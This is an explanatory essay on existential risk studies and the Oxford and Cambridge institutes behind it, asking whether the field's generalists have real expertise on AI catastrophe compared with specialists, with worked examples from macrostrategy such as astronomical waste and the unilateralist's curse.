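# Existential risk studies and its claim to expertise on AI catastrophe

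## What the Oxford and Cambridge institutes claimed

Existential risk studies covers events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, as well as lesser global disasters. The field grew up around the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Its researchers try to work out, among other things, how likely an AI catastrophe is.

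That question draws on many subjects. Machine learning bears on what future systems will be able to do and whether their developers can control what the systems aim at. Economics and the study of computer hardware bear on how soon such systems will arrive and who can afford them. If the danger comes through an engineered pandemic or an attack on power grids, answering it requires virology or computer security. Whether governments would restrain a dangerous technology or race each other to it is a question for international relations and law, and whether a badly damaged society would recover is one for historians and disaster researchers. Someone then has to combine these partial judgements into a probability and decide which outcomes count as catastrophes, which is partly an ethical decision.

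University departments are divided by subject, and none has the job of combining what the different subjects find. A virologist can spend a whole career without needing a view on arms races. A whole-picture question is one whose answer depends on several disciplines at once, and its component specialists are the experts in each of those disciplines. The novelist H. G. Wells noticed the gap between departments at the start of the twentieth century. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) quotes at length a lecture in which he asked why nobody should assemble the forecasts of specialists in each science into one ordered picture of the future.

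### Terms

In *Existential risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This covers extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a civilisation that survives but permanently stalls far below what it could have reached. An existential catastrophe is the bad outcome itself. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord of FHI proposed defining an existential catastrophe instead as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. They thought Bostrom's wording missed cases such as a worldwide tyranny that lasts for a long time and then falls.

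A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, from which humanity might recover. The definitions that Beard and Torres collect set different thresholds, from serious damage to human well-being on a global scale to the deaths of about 10% of the world's people (roughly 800 million today) or comparable damage. Two researchers who agree on every fact can therefore give quite different probabilities of a "global catastrophe".

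FHI called its broadest research macrostrategy. Bostrom described it as the study of how people's actions today may be linked to humanity's long-term fate. Anders Sandberg, one of FHI's first researchers, preferred to call it a search for crucial considerations, meaning ideas or facts that would radically change which course of action looks best.

### From one paper to two institutes

Scientists had warned of particular catastrophes long before existential risk studies existed. Veterans of the atomic bomb project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and in the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled how soot from burning cities could block sunlight after a nuclear war. Most of these people warned of dangers close to their own work. Beard and Torres date existential risk studies as a unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, because he treated the whole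 class of dangers together. Bostrom argued that existential risks share features that make ordinary risk management ineffective, and that some of the most serious were almost unrecognised.

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur whose gift of more than £70 million to Oxford was then the largest in its history. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), reports that FHI's small share was enough to pay a few people for three years. Academic funders like research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), FHI began with none of these. In its early years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and much of their work was on the ethics of human enhancement, partly funded by a European Union grant.

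In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risk, where AI was one of several topics. The same year Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an edited volume on dangers from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. CSER followed at Cambridge in 2012, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator, as its founding executive director.

Sandberg reports that between 2005 and 2016 FHI received about 60% of its money from the Oxford school that Martin had endowed, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to the effective altruism movement, then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the staff grew to around 40. Sandberg welcomed the new money because researchers no longer felt obliged to write papers that other academics would recognise, sometimes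 on topics they thought less important. It also meant that outsiders with no stake in the mission had fewer occasions to judge the work.

### Three waves

Researchers in the field have never quite agreed on what they are studying or how to study it. Beard and Torres, who have both worked in the field, divide its history up to 2020 into three "waves" that differ in their definitions, values, classifications of risk and methods. The waves overlap, and many researchers have moved between them.

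The members of the earliest wave, Bostrom's, were transhumanists who hoped that technology would take humanity beyond its present biological limits. Many also believed that more happy lives make the world better, even if those lives are in the distant future. On these views, the worst thing about a catastrophe is the loss of an immense future, and even permanent stagnation counts as a disaster. The usual method was to sort dangers by their main cause, trace the events leading from trigger to disaster, and look for a way to interrupt them.

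These researchers also took up a stranger method, anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that the reasoner exists at a particular place and time. The best-known example is the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie defended at book length. Suppose that about 100 billion people have lived so far, and that you treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. The chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two if the final total is 200 billion, and one in a thousand if it is 100 trillion. Your early place is 500 times more likely if the total is the smaller one, so you should shift your belief towards an early end by that factor. According to Beard and Torres, researchers in the field widely accept such arguments, while outsiders are generally sceptical.

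After 2009 a longtermist wave arrived with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources. Longtermism is the ethical view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority now, and it doesn't require a commitment to transhumanism. Longtermists compare causes by how neglected, tractable and important they are, and many chose AI on those grounds without necessarily thinking it the most likely cause of disaster. They also routinely assigned probabilities to almost everything, using surveys of experts, simple models and individual best guesses. Because they regard a probability as a degree of belief, they can assign one on thin evidence and revise it later. Most of the probabilities now cited for AI catastrophe come from this practice.

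The systems-oriented wave took shape in the 2010s as people joined the field from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. They doubt that single causes explain much. In a supervolcanic eruption, for example, people die because ash dims the sun worldwide and harvests fail, so a world with different food supplies might survive the same eruption. Researchers in this wave hold varied ethical views, care less about maximising future value, and define their terms more loosely. They are as likely to study how people misuse AI, or how it interacts with other strains on society, as to study a machine that escapes control.

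These differences matter for any claim to expertise. In this field, a longtermist who estimates the probability of AI catastrophe and a systems researcher who thinks the estimate singles out the wrong cause may not agree on what would settle their dispute, whereas a physicist and their critic usually can.

### What the institutes said about themselves

On the first version of FHI's website, in October 2005, its founders wrote that the institute aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". By 2007 the mission was to "pursue big picture questions for humanity", and in 2008 "to bring excellent scholarship to bear" on them. In 2011 FHI called itself "the leading research centre" looking at such questions, a phrase that Sandberg himself calls boastful. In 2016 it described its mission more carefully. It would "shed light on crucial considerations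 for humanity's future", and would take up a question only if it was critically important, unduly neglected, and open to some approach that might yield an answer or a useful insight. In the last revision, in 2020, the staff settled on a "unique world-leading research center". The word "macrostrategy" appears in none of these statements. By Sandberg's account, it emerged only in the later years, as a name for work that FHI had been doing all along.

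CSER's researchers described their purpose more narrowly. On its website in 2024, CSER said it was dedicated to "the study and mitigation of risks" that might lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The statement does not commit CSER to evaluating humanity's prospects as a whole, and it gives reducing the risks equal weight with studying them.

Statements like these can support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the questions deserve serious study. A stronger claim is that the field has its own methods and results. The strongest is that the field is the proper authority on questions about the whole picture, so a government that wants to know the probability of an AI catastrophe should ask existential risk researchers before asking machine learning engineers or scholars of international relations.

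Both institutes made the modest claim, which is easy to defend. Bostrom often pointed out that scholars had published far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. Neglect alone does not show that anyone can make progress, which is presumably why FHI's 2016 criteria included having some idea of how to find an answer.

FHI also claimed to have produced methods and results. In the institute's closing statement, its former staff wrote that one of its major contributions was showing that "it was even possible to do rigorous research on big picture questions". The staff of its *Macrostrategy Research Group* wrote that many of the field's core concepts and techniques came from FHI scholars. These are FHI's judgments of its own work, but concrete results support them. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and the biologist Michael Bonsall, for example, used evidence from the distant past to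 set an upper limit on the rate at which natural hazards could wipe out humanity. As a rough illustration, Homo sapiens has lasted some 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1% in each century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99 to the power 3,000, which is less than one in a trillion. The natural risk must therefore be far lower than 1% a century, unless our survival misleads us because only survivors can look back, a possibility the researchers had to address. Sandberg takes the result as a strong case that humanity's own activities are the greater danger. The result gives no probability of extinction from any particular activity, including AI.

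According to Sandberg, FHI rested on the assumption that people can investigate long-term outcomes with some rigour and reach conclusions that help with decisions. He reports that finding out how far this was true remained a major part of the research.

The claim to authority is harder to find. "Humanity's best effort" was an aspiration, and "leading research centre" compared FHI only with other research centres, when there were hardly any. The institutes did not claim in their mission statements that specialists in the component fields should defer to them. FHI went somewhat further in practice. Sandberg lists credentials and "staying in one's lane" among the things its culture played down. He found many job applicants too narrow and too little interested in connecting their research with other people's, so FHI set up a two-year programme in 2018 to train researchers who would do so. Its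 researchers surveyed AI experts about the future of AI and found little consensus and good reason to doubt the forecasts. FHI staff also gave evidence to the British parliament, and Ord advised the office of the United Nations Secretary-General. Officials who ask for advice on existential risk probably treat the adviser as an authority, even if the adviser does not claim to be one.

FHI also announced a policy that is hard to reconcile with owning a subject. Its researchers meant to find a neglected topic, show that progress was possible and, as Sandberg puts it, "hand it off to others as the topic matures". They largely wound down their work on human enhancement after 2010 and passed their research on insurance risk to another Oxford group. Their AI governance team left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, although its immediate motive was to escape university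 rules. On this model, generalists have an advantage before specialists exist and lose it as specialists appear. But even when AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity each have their own experts, somebody still has to combine what they know into an answer about catastrophe, and FHI never said who would take over that job.

### The closure of FHI and what followed

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the university closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His colleagues had invented a joke unit of work, the Oxford, equal to reading and writing the 308 emails needed to get one small, already approved grant into FHI's account. He concedes that FHI put too little effort into its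 relations with the faculty. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote more bluntly that during his time there FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

Oxford said little about closing FHI. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, quotes a university spokesperson who called the decision difficult and thanked FHI for an important contribution to the study of humanity's future. The phrase "eugenics on steroids" comes from Émile Torres, who co-wrote the history of the three waves and was by then one of the field's fiercest critics. The university told Ough that it regularly reviews how it organises research, and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work. Bostrom told Ough that Oxford's stated reason was that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. In January 2023 Bostrom had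 published, with an apology, a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended and investigated him, and decided that August that he was not a racist. He says that officials denied any link between the email and the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

None of these accounts blames the quarrel on the quality of FHI's research. But Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the philosophers valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. That suggests the faculty and the institute had no common standard for judging the work, which is a problem for a claim to expertise even if it explains only part of the quarrel.

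CSER continued at Cambridge. Bostrom is now founder and director of research of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, according to the biography on his *Media resources and contact information* page. Other former staff went to AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. The careers charity 80,000 Hours considers Forethought, a research group that studies the challenges of very rapid AI progress, the clearest current example of an organisation devoted to AI macrostrategy. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a guide written no earlier than December 2025, estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI. It also says that the field still has no single agreed name, and warns applicants that they will often be unable to check their conclusions against reality.

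## The charge of generalism and how to test it

If macrostrategy researchers often cannot check their conclusions against reality, outsiders need some other reason to believe them. People usually trust researchers because they know their subject better than anyone else, but critics doubt that existential risk studies has a subject of its own. A researcher who estimates the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic, for example, needs some virology. If the researcher takes it from virologists, they add only arithmetic. If they judge the virology unaided, they are speaking outside their competence and should have asked a virologist. The same problem arises with machine learning, international relations and every other subject on which the field's answers depend, so the field seems to lack expertise either way.

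Critics usually press one half of this dilemma. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods make the charge of incompetence in *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*. They complain that Bostrom's 2002 paper is mostly lists with few citations, and that he classed genocide as a local disaster without drawing on the scholars who study it. They think those scholars would have changed his analysis. People who commit genocide try to remake humanity permanently, which could count as an existential risk on Bostrom's own definition. Schuster and Woods also repeated his comparison of the number of papers on dung beetles and on human extinction. In March 2020 the Scopus database returned 2,103 papers on dung beetles, 100 on "human extinction" and 7,166 on genocide. These counts show that a large neighbouring literature existed, but not that it answered Bostrom's question, since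 historians of genocide seldom estimate the chance that everyone dies.

Other critics have a low opinion of the arithmetic. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the field's high estimates of risk. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's podcast, he said that a journal editor had described the arguments Thorstad was criticising as ranging "from silly napkin math to speculative metaphysics". Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have attacked the field's methods from inside it.

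### What makes someone an expert

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman defined an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a subject, far more than most people have, and the skill to use them on new questions. He separated a subject's primary questions, which its researchers want to answer, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. An expert in the strong sense knows a great deal about both, while someone who has mastered only the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense. A person could therefore read everything written about AI catastrophe, describe every argument fairly, and still be badly wrong about how likely a catastrophe is.

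In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans base expertise on experience and give little weight to certificates. One of their cases is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria. After fallout from Chernobyl reached the hills, the farmers knew things about sheep and grazing land that government scientists had overlooked. Collins and Evans regard such people as uncertified experts in small specialist groups, and reject the term "lay experts".

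Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field and add to it. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss the field competently with its practitioners without being able to do the work. A researcher with interactional expertise in virology is in a better position than the dilemma allows. Rather than just copying out a number, they can tell which of the virologists' claims are disputed and notice when a figure rests on an assumption that doesn't hold in the case at hand. But this expertise doesn't equip them to settle the virologists' disputes. The appeal to experience also raises a difficulty, because nobody has experience of human extinction. Existential risk researchers can have experience only of the component subjects, lesser disasters, or estimating the risk.

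### Specialists trespass too

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne examines people who are competent in one field and pass judgment in another. His leading example is the chemist Linus Pauling, a winner of two Nobel Prizes, who insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer even after medical studies had found otherwise. Ballantyne holds that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence, and that a trespasser lacks one or both.

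Ballantyne's argument also counts against specialists, because his main concern is with hybridized questions, his term for what amount to whole-picture questions. One of his examples is what caused the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on this question, and a palaeontologist who announces the answer from fossils alone is trespassing on the other three fields. Similarly, a machine learning researcher who puts the probability of AI catastrophe close to zero, or close to one, is also making a judgment about how governments and companies will behave. The critics therefore can't simply prefer component specialists to generalists, since the specialists also lack much of the relevant competence. But this gives generalists no advantage either, since they may be trespassing in every field at once.

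Ballantyne thinks most of the defences that trespassers offer are weak. Existential risk researchers are most likely to argue that their skills carry over to other fields. Many come from philosophy or mathematics and may think that clear reasoning and careful use of probability work anywhere. Ballantyne reviews psychological research that makes this doubtful. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys shot at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth, so knowledge did transfer, but between two very similar tasks. In another experiment, people who solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare with the same structure. And when researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked the captain's age, about three quarters answered with a number. The children had applied a skill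 to a problem where it was useless, and a researcher who puts a probability on everything may sometimes be doing the same.

Ballantyne allows people to investigate questions outside their competence, provided that they don't hold confident opinions about the answers. He also allows conditional claims. An existential risk researcher could say what would follow if a certain kind of pathogen were feasible, and leave virologists to say whether it is. That is honest, but estimating the probability of catastrophe requires knowing how likely the pathogen is to be feasible, and for that the researcher must still rely on virologists. Ballantyne also advises people never to trespass alone. Someone answering a hybridized question should work with colleagues from the other fields, who can test the answer against what they know. Good practice at an institute like FHI or CSER fits this advice, but so does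 a committee of specialists with no existential risk researcher on it.

### Yampolskiy's counter-charge

Some defenders of work on AI risk say that its critics are the ones speaking outside their competence. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy calls many of the AI researchers who dismiss the danger "wrong experts". He argues that most of them know one branch of AI, such as computer vision, and that knowing how to build a system is different from knowing how to make it safe. He compares them to an expert on cement, who need not know where to put a building's emergency exits. He adds that AI researchers' careers and incomes depend on unobstructed development. His examples of scepticism include a panel of AI scientists that in 2009 declared itself "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors".

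Yampolskiy's point about competence is sound. Someone who trains image classifiers has no special knowledge of whether people could control a much more capable system. But the person in his comparison who knows about emergency exits corresponds to a technical safety researcher who studies how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it. A philosopher or policy researcher at FHI or CSER doesn't qualify just by working on existential risk. Yampolskiy says we should heavily discount the opinions of commentators who lack formal training in AI safety, and he complains about the attention that web developers and psychologists receive. Applied evenly, his rule would also discount many existential risk researchers, although he lists both institutes among the university centres for AI safety research.

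The comparison doesn't fully support technical safety researchers either. An expert on emergency exits doesn't necessarily know how often buildings catch fire or whether landlords obey the fire code. The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on similar questions, such as whether companies will use the safety methods that researchers give them. Exit designers can also learn from drills and past fires, whereas Yampolskiy concedes that superintelligent systems don't yet exist, so nobody can test whether they are safe. The consensus he cites within the AI safety community is weak evidence that the danger is serious, since people often join that community because they already believe it is.

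### Winning a problem and understanding it

Ballantyne writes as though each question already belonged to certain fields. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, raises the question of who decides which field a question belongs to. The sociologist Andrew Abbott had already studied how this happens among professions. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), on American and English lawyers, he argued that professions compete for work and that this competition determines their history. He developed the theory in *The System of Professions* (1988). A profession has jurisdiction over a problem when others accept that its members should deal with it. A review of the book, also titled *The system of professions*, mentions that psychotherapists took over work from the clergy and that lawyers and accountants negotiated a settlement.

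Abbott thought professions win such contests through abstraction. Any trade can set up a licence or a code of ethics. In a passage quoted in *The professions as an object of study* (2008), he argues that only an occupation with abstract knowledge can redefine its problems and "seize new problems". The concept of existential risk is such an abstraction. Once Bostrom had put nuclear war, pandemics and AI into a single class, people who studied the class could present each as part of their own subject.

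A profession can win jurisdiction over a problem without knowing more about it than its rivals. Psychotherapists are a good example. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals had little scientific support despite their credentials. If governments start asking existential risk researchers about AI catastrophe, the researchers will have won jurisdiction, but they may still know no more than the people they displaced. Equally, a field with little standing in universities may know something true. FHI was unusual in planning to give its topics away as they matured, whereas a profession of the kind Abbott describes would have defended them.

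### What an outsider can check

Goldman asked how a layperson could reasonably decide between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert too. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of bias, and track records. An official who hears an existential risk researcher and a machine learning engineer give very different answers could in principle use all five, but most of them are weak in this case.

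The official can't check technical premises, but can notice whether one side answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats this as a real but delicate sign of expertise, since a practised debater can look well informed. Credentials help less, because they rest on agreement between those who award them and those who receive them. Evidence of bias can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. AI developers have an obvious interest in reassuring the public. But existential risk researchers have often depended on donors who already thought the risks were large, and Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract money.

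Agreement between experts seems more promising, and Goldman used probability theory to show when it adds support for a claim. Suppose an expert would believe a claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Learning that she believes it multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If a second expert is equally reliable and reached the same view independently, his agreement multiplies the odds by another 4, making 16 in all. If he instead repeats her view with probability 0.9 whether the claim is true or false, his agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the total stays at 4 however many people like him agree.

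A second expert's agreement counts as evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first expert when she is right than when she is wrong. He could meet this condition by doing his own experiments, or by examining her reasons critically before accepting them. Existential risk researchers have often worked in the same few institutes and read the same books, so ten similar estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe may be little more evidence than one. The same caution applies to machine learning researchers who share a low estimate. Goldman thought that people in any discipline commonly influence one another, directly or through someone they all follow.

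He considered a track record perhaps the best evidence. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. A layperson who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person knows something, without understanding how. Nobody can build such a record on human extinction. If it happens, no one will be left to check, and each year of survival is almost equally likely whether the annual risk is one in a thousand or one in a million. Forecasting tournaments can score the same people on shorter-term questions, but skill at those may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

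An official in this position may have to choose whom to believe anyway. Collins and Evans observe that political decisions usually have to be made before scientists agree. It would help to know whether the existential risk researcher has anything to offer that the specialists lack.

### The pooled-panel test

The dilemma works only if the component subjects, put side by side, cover the whole question. They may not. A hydrologist knows how often a river floods and a mechanic knows how often a generator fails to start, but neither of them studies what a flood would do to the generator. The best reply to the critics is that whole-picture questions have parts like this, which belong to no component specialist. Existential risk researchers might know something about those parts in any of five ways:

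- They might notice a question that nobody has asked, because it fell between departments.
- They might find a consideration that reverses a decision. A levee protects a town, for example, but if people then build thousands of houses behind it, the next great flood may do more damage than it would have done without the levee.
- They might devise methods for events without precedent, as Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall did for natural extinction risk.
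- They might combine the components correctly, allowing for the ways in which one failure makes another more likely.
- They might compare risks on a common scale. A virologist and a nuclear strategist can each explain why their own danger is serious, and neither is trained to say which deserves the next million pounds.

Each of these is only a candidate, and a list of things that generalists could know doesn't show that they know them. One test is to compare the generalist with an imagined panel of specialists, one from every subject on which the question depends. The members pool their findings, explain them to each other, ask questions and do the arithmetic. They carry out no new research, and none of them has studied the whole question before. The claim to distinctive expertise succeeds only if this panel would lack the knowledge that the generalist claims to have, and there is evidence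 that what the generalist claims is true. Otherwise, the generalist has either borrowed knowledge from the specialists or holds an unsupported opinion that they don't share.

Suppose a hospital beside a river keeps its backup generator in the basement and wants to know how often it will lose all power. A flood cuts the mains supply about once in 100 years, and the generator fails on one start in 50. Multiplying these figures gives a total blackout once in 5,000 years. But any flood high enough to cut the mains will also disable the generator, so the true figure is about once in 100 years, which is 50 times as often.

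A generalist who notices that floodwater could reach the hospital's generator helps the hospital, but this knowledge fails the test. The hydrologist knows how high the water rises and the mechanic knows where the generator stands, so a panel that talked for ten minutes would probably see the risk. It would miss the risk only if its members sent in their figures separately and never met. Specialists in different university departments work roughly this way, which may explain why a generalist can be useful without knowing anything that specialists could not put together themselves.

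Now suppose the generalist has spent years collecting records of 50 hospital blackouts and found that in most of them a single event disabled both the mains and the backup. None of the specialists studies hospital blackouts as a class, so the panel would lack this finding. The records are evidence that it is true, so it passes the test. If the generalist had only a strong feeling that hospitals are more fragile than engineers suppose, the panel would lack that too, but it would fail the test because no evidence would support it.

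The result can also change with time. The first person to ask whether the flood would reach the generator raised a question that the hydrologist and the mechanic had missed. Once those two have heard it, they can answer it without help, so asking it first gives the generalist no lasting authority over the answer. The generalist with the blackout records has a more durable advantage, because new cases keep arriving and someone has to study them. Existential risk researchers have no past human extinctions to study, so when they claim to know something that the panel would not, they have to rely on less direct evidence, such as near misses, the fossil record, smaller disasters or mathematical argument.

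## Macrostrategy and the search for considerations that reverse a decision

FHI's macrostrategy researchers looked for crucial considerations, which can reverse the case for an action. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), a lecture at an effective altruism conference, Bostrom described a hiker who is fine-tuning a route and deciding how much water to carry. The hiker then notices that the compass magnet has come loose and the needle could be pointing anywhere, which makes the adjustments worthless. Bostrom defined a crucial consideration for a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, as one that radically changes the expected value of a high-level subgoal. A subgoal, such as faster economic growth, is something people pursue because they think it serves their final aim.

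His first example was whether to vote. It seems that you should, to help put the better candidate in office. But one vote almost never decides an election, so you could use the time better. Then again, if a better government is worth £100 to each of 60 million people, a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election is worth £600 in total, which easily justifies the time it takes to vote. Yet your vote can only decide a close election, and in a close election about half the voters choose the worse candidate. Either the candidates are nearly equal or voters can barely tell which is better, and in both cases your vote adds little. You may think you judge better than most voters, but most voters think the same about themselves, so your confidence is weak evidence that you do.

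Bostrom called a series of reversals like this a deliberation ladder. He added a few more rungs and stopped because "we ran out of steam", though there was no reason to think the argument had ended. Another of his examples was whether to fund nanotechnology. The technology promises better medicine but also new weapons. If responsible people don't develop it, irresponsible people will. But if the responsible people are already ahead, extra money only leaves less time to prepare. The next reversal came from Eric Drexler, an early advocate of nanotechnology, who had argued that nobody will prepare seriously until a large project begins. A project that begins early will take longer, so an early start allows more preparation.

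Decision theorists already had a way to handle a single reversal. They calculate the value of information, which is how much better you can expect to do by learning something before you act. Suppose you think a project has a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4. If you could find out first which it is, you would go ahead only in the good case, for an expected value of 7, so the information is worth 3. Bostrom added an explanation of why reversals might keep coming for someone who wants to improve the whole future. Billions of people have tried to raise a healthy family and learned from the results, but nobody has had feedback on an attempt to improve the next billion years.

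### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

Bostrom had worked out the best-known reversal in macrostrategy eleven years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He began by estimating how many possible lives are lost by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each supported 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at a time. At one lifetime per century, each second of delay loses more than 10 trillion possible lives. Bostrom also considered simulated people. A civilisation might get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ simulated lives per century, or about 10²⁹ for each second of delay.

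These figures seem to imply that a utilitarian should hurry, since bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. Bostrom reversed this conclusion by arguing that delay loses only a small part of a very long future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose that the settled galaxies would support life at a constant level for a billion years. One percent of that time is 10 million years, so raising the probability of reaching this future by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least 10 million years. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom put the figure at over 10 million. People can realistically affect delays of only years or decades, so he concluded that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed. This comparison doesn't depend on the number of lives, so large errors in the population estimates don't affect it.

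Bostrom's argument requires an aggregative ethics, in which one person's welfare counts for no less because many other people are also happy. It also requires welfare to count equally whenever it occurs. He thought a view could depart somewhat from both conditions and still reach his conclusion. But at a constant discount rate of 1% a year, delaying everything by one year cuts its total value by about 1%. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of about one year instead of 10 million years, however many people the future might hold.

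Other people deny that failing to create happy people is a loss. On a person-affecting view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. Bostrom estimated that, on this view, sudden extinction would deprive about six billion people of some 40 years of life each, a disaster comparable in scale to world poverty or disease. This view also gives a reason to develop advanced technology quickly, because if it could extend life enormously, everyone who dies of old age before it arrives misses the benefit.

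Economists already used opportunity costs, expected values and discounting, and in 1928 one of them, Frank Ramsey, condemned discounting later enjoyments. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99% of people, because it would also end humanity's future. Bostrom's contribution was to compare the value of speed and safety directly and show how far safety outweighs speed on total utilitarian assumptions. An astronomer, an economist and a moral philosopher could easily check every step together, though they might never have thought of making the comparison. They could not settle whether to accept those ethical assumptions, and critics say that existential risk researchers hold unusual values.

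### Whether to speed up AI

The same steps apply to AI. Very capable AI could cure diseases, which is a reason to build it quickly. But on total utilitarian assumptions, a delay of a few years is worth it if it makes AI even slightly safer. In his lecture, Bostrom guessed that AI should arrive a little later than it would by default. He also wanted slower progress in computer hardware, because faster computers would probably bring AI sooner, leave less time to prepare, and might let people build it without understanding it well. He did not consider this argument conclusive.

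One reason for doubt is that humanity also faces danger while it waits. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg sets out the argument that a safe superintelligent AI could reduce the risks from biotechnology, nanotechnology and much else, so delaying it leaves people exposed to those risks for longer. This favours what he calls a "cautious but speedy approach to AI". He adds that AI safety researchers still disagree about whether the argument is correct.

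The disagreement depends on whether safety research during a delay would reduce the risk from AI by more than the delay adds from other dangers. Suppose, using invented figures, that building AI now carries a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, that other dangers carry a 0.1% chance each year, and that safe AI would remove those other dangers. If developers go ahead now, humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk from the other dangers. Waiting is still better if safety research in that decade cuts the AI risk to 8%, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.99 × 0.92, or about 91%. It is worse if research cuts the AI risk only to 9.5%, which gives a chance of 0.99 × 0.905, or about 89.6%.

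Competition can reverse the answer again, because careless developers may overtake the careful ones if only the careful ones wait. Bostrom wanted the leading project to be years ahead of its nearest rival, so that it could slow down at the end and add safety measures without losing its lead. On a person-affecting view, the deaths that would occur during a delay also count heavily against it.

Macrostrategy researchers have identified what the decision depends on, but specialists know more about each figure that goes into it. Once somebody has written down the comparison, a panel of these specialists could use it at least as well as Bostrom could.

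### The unilateralist's curse

Governments and companies often decide separately whether to do something that will affect everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes harmful actions too likely, even if everyone means well. In one of its scenarios, each of 20 countries can cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth does it anyway.

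In the model of the unilateralist's curse, an action has some true value, and each of N agents estimates that value with an independent random error. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero. If each agent has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the probability that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then makes the mistake about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, and with 20 it is about 97%. This happens even if no agent is selfish or biased towards acting, because the action is taken whenever the highest estimate is above zero.

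Agents can correct for this by sharing information, voting, or requiring a higher estimate before they act. If the true values of possible actions also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, four agents do best to act only on estimates above 1. In the example, this threshold cuts the chance that somebody takes the harmful action from about 50% to 9%.

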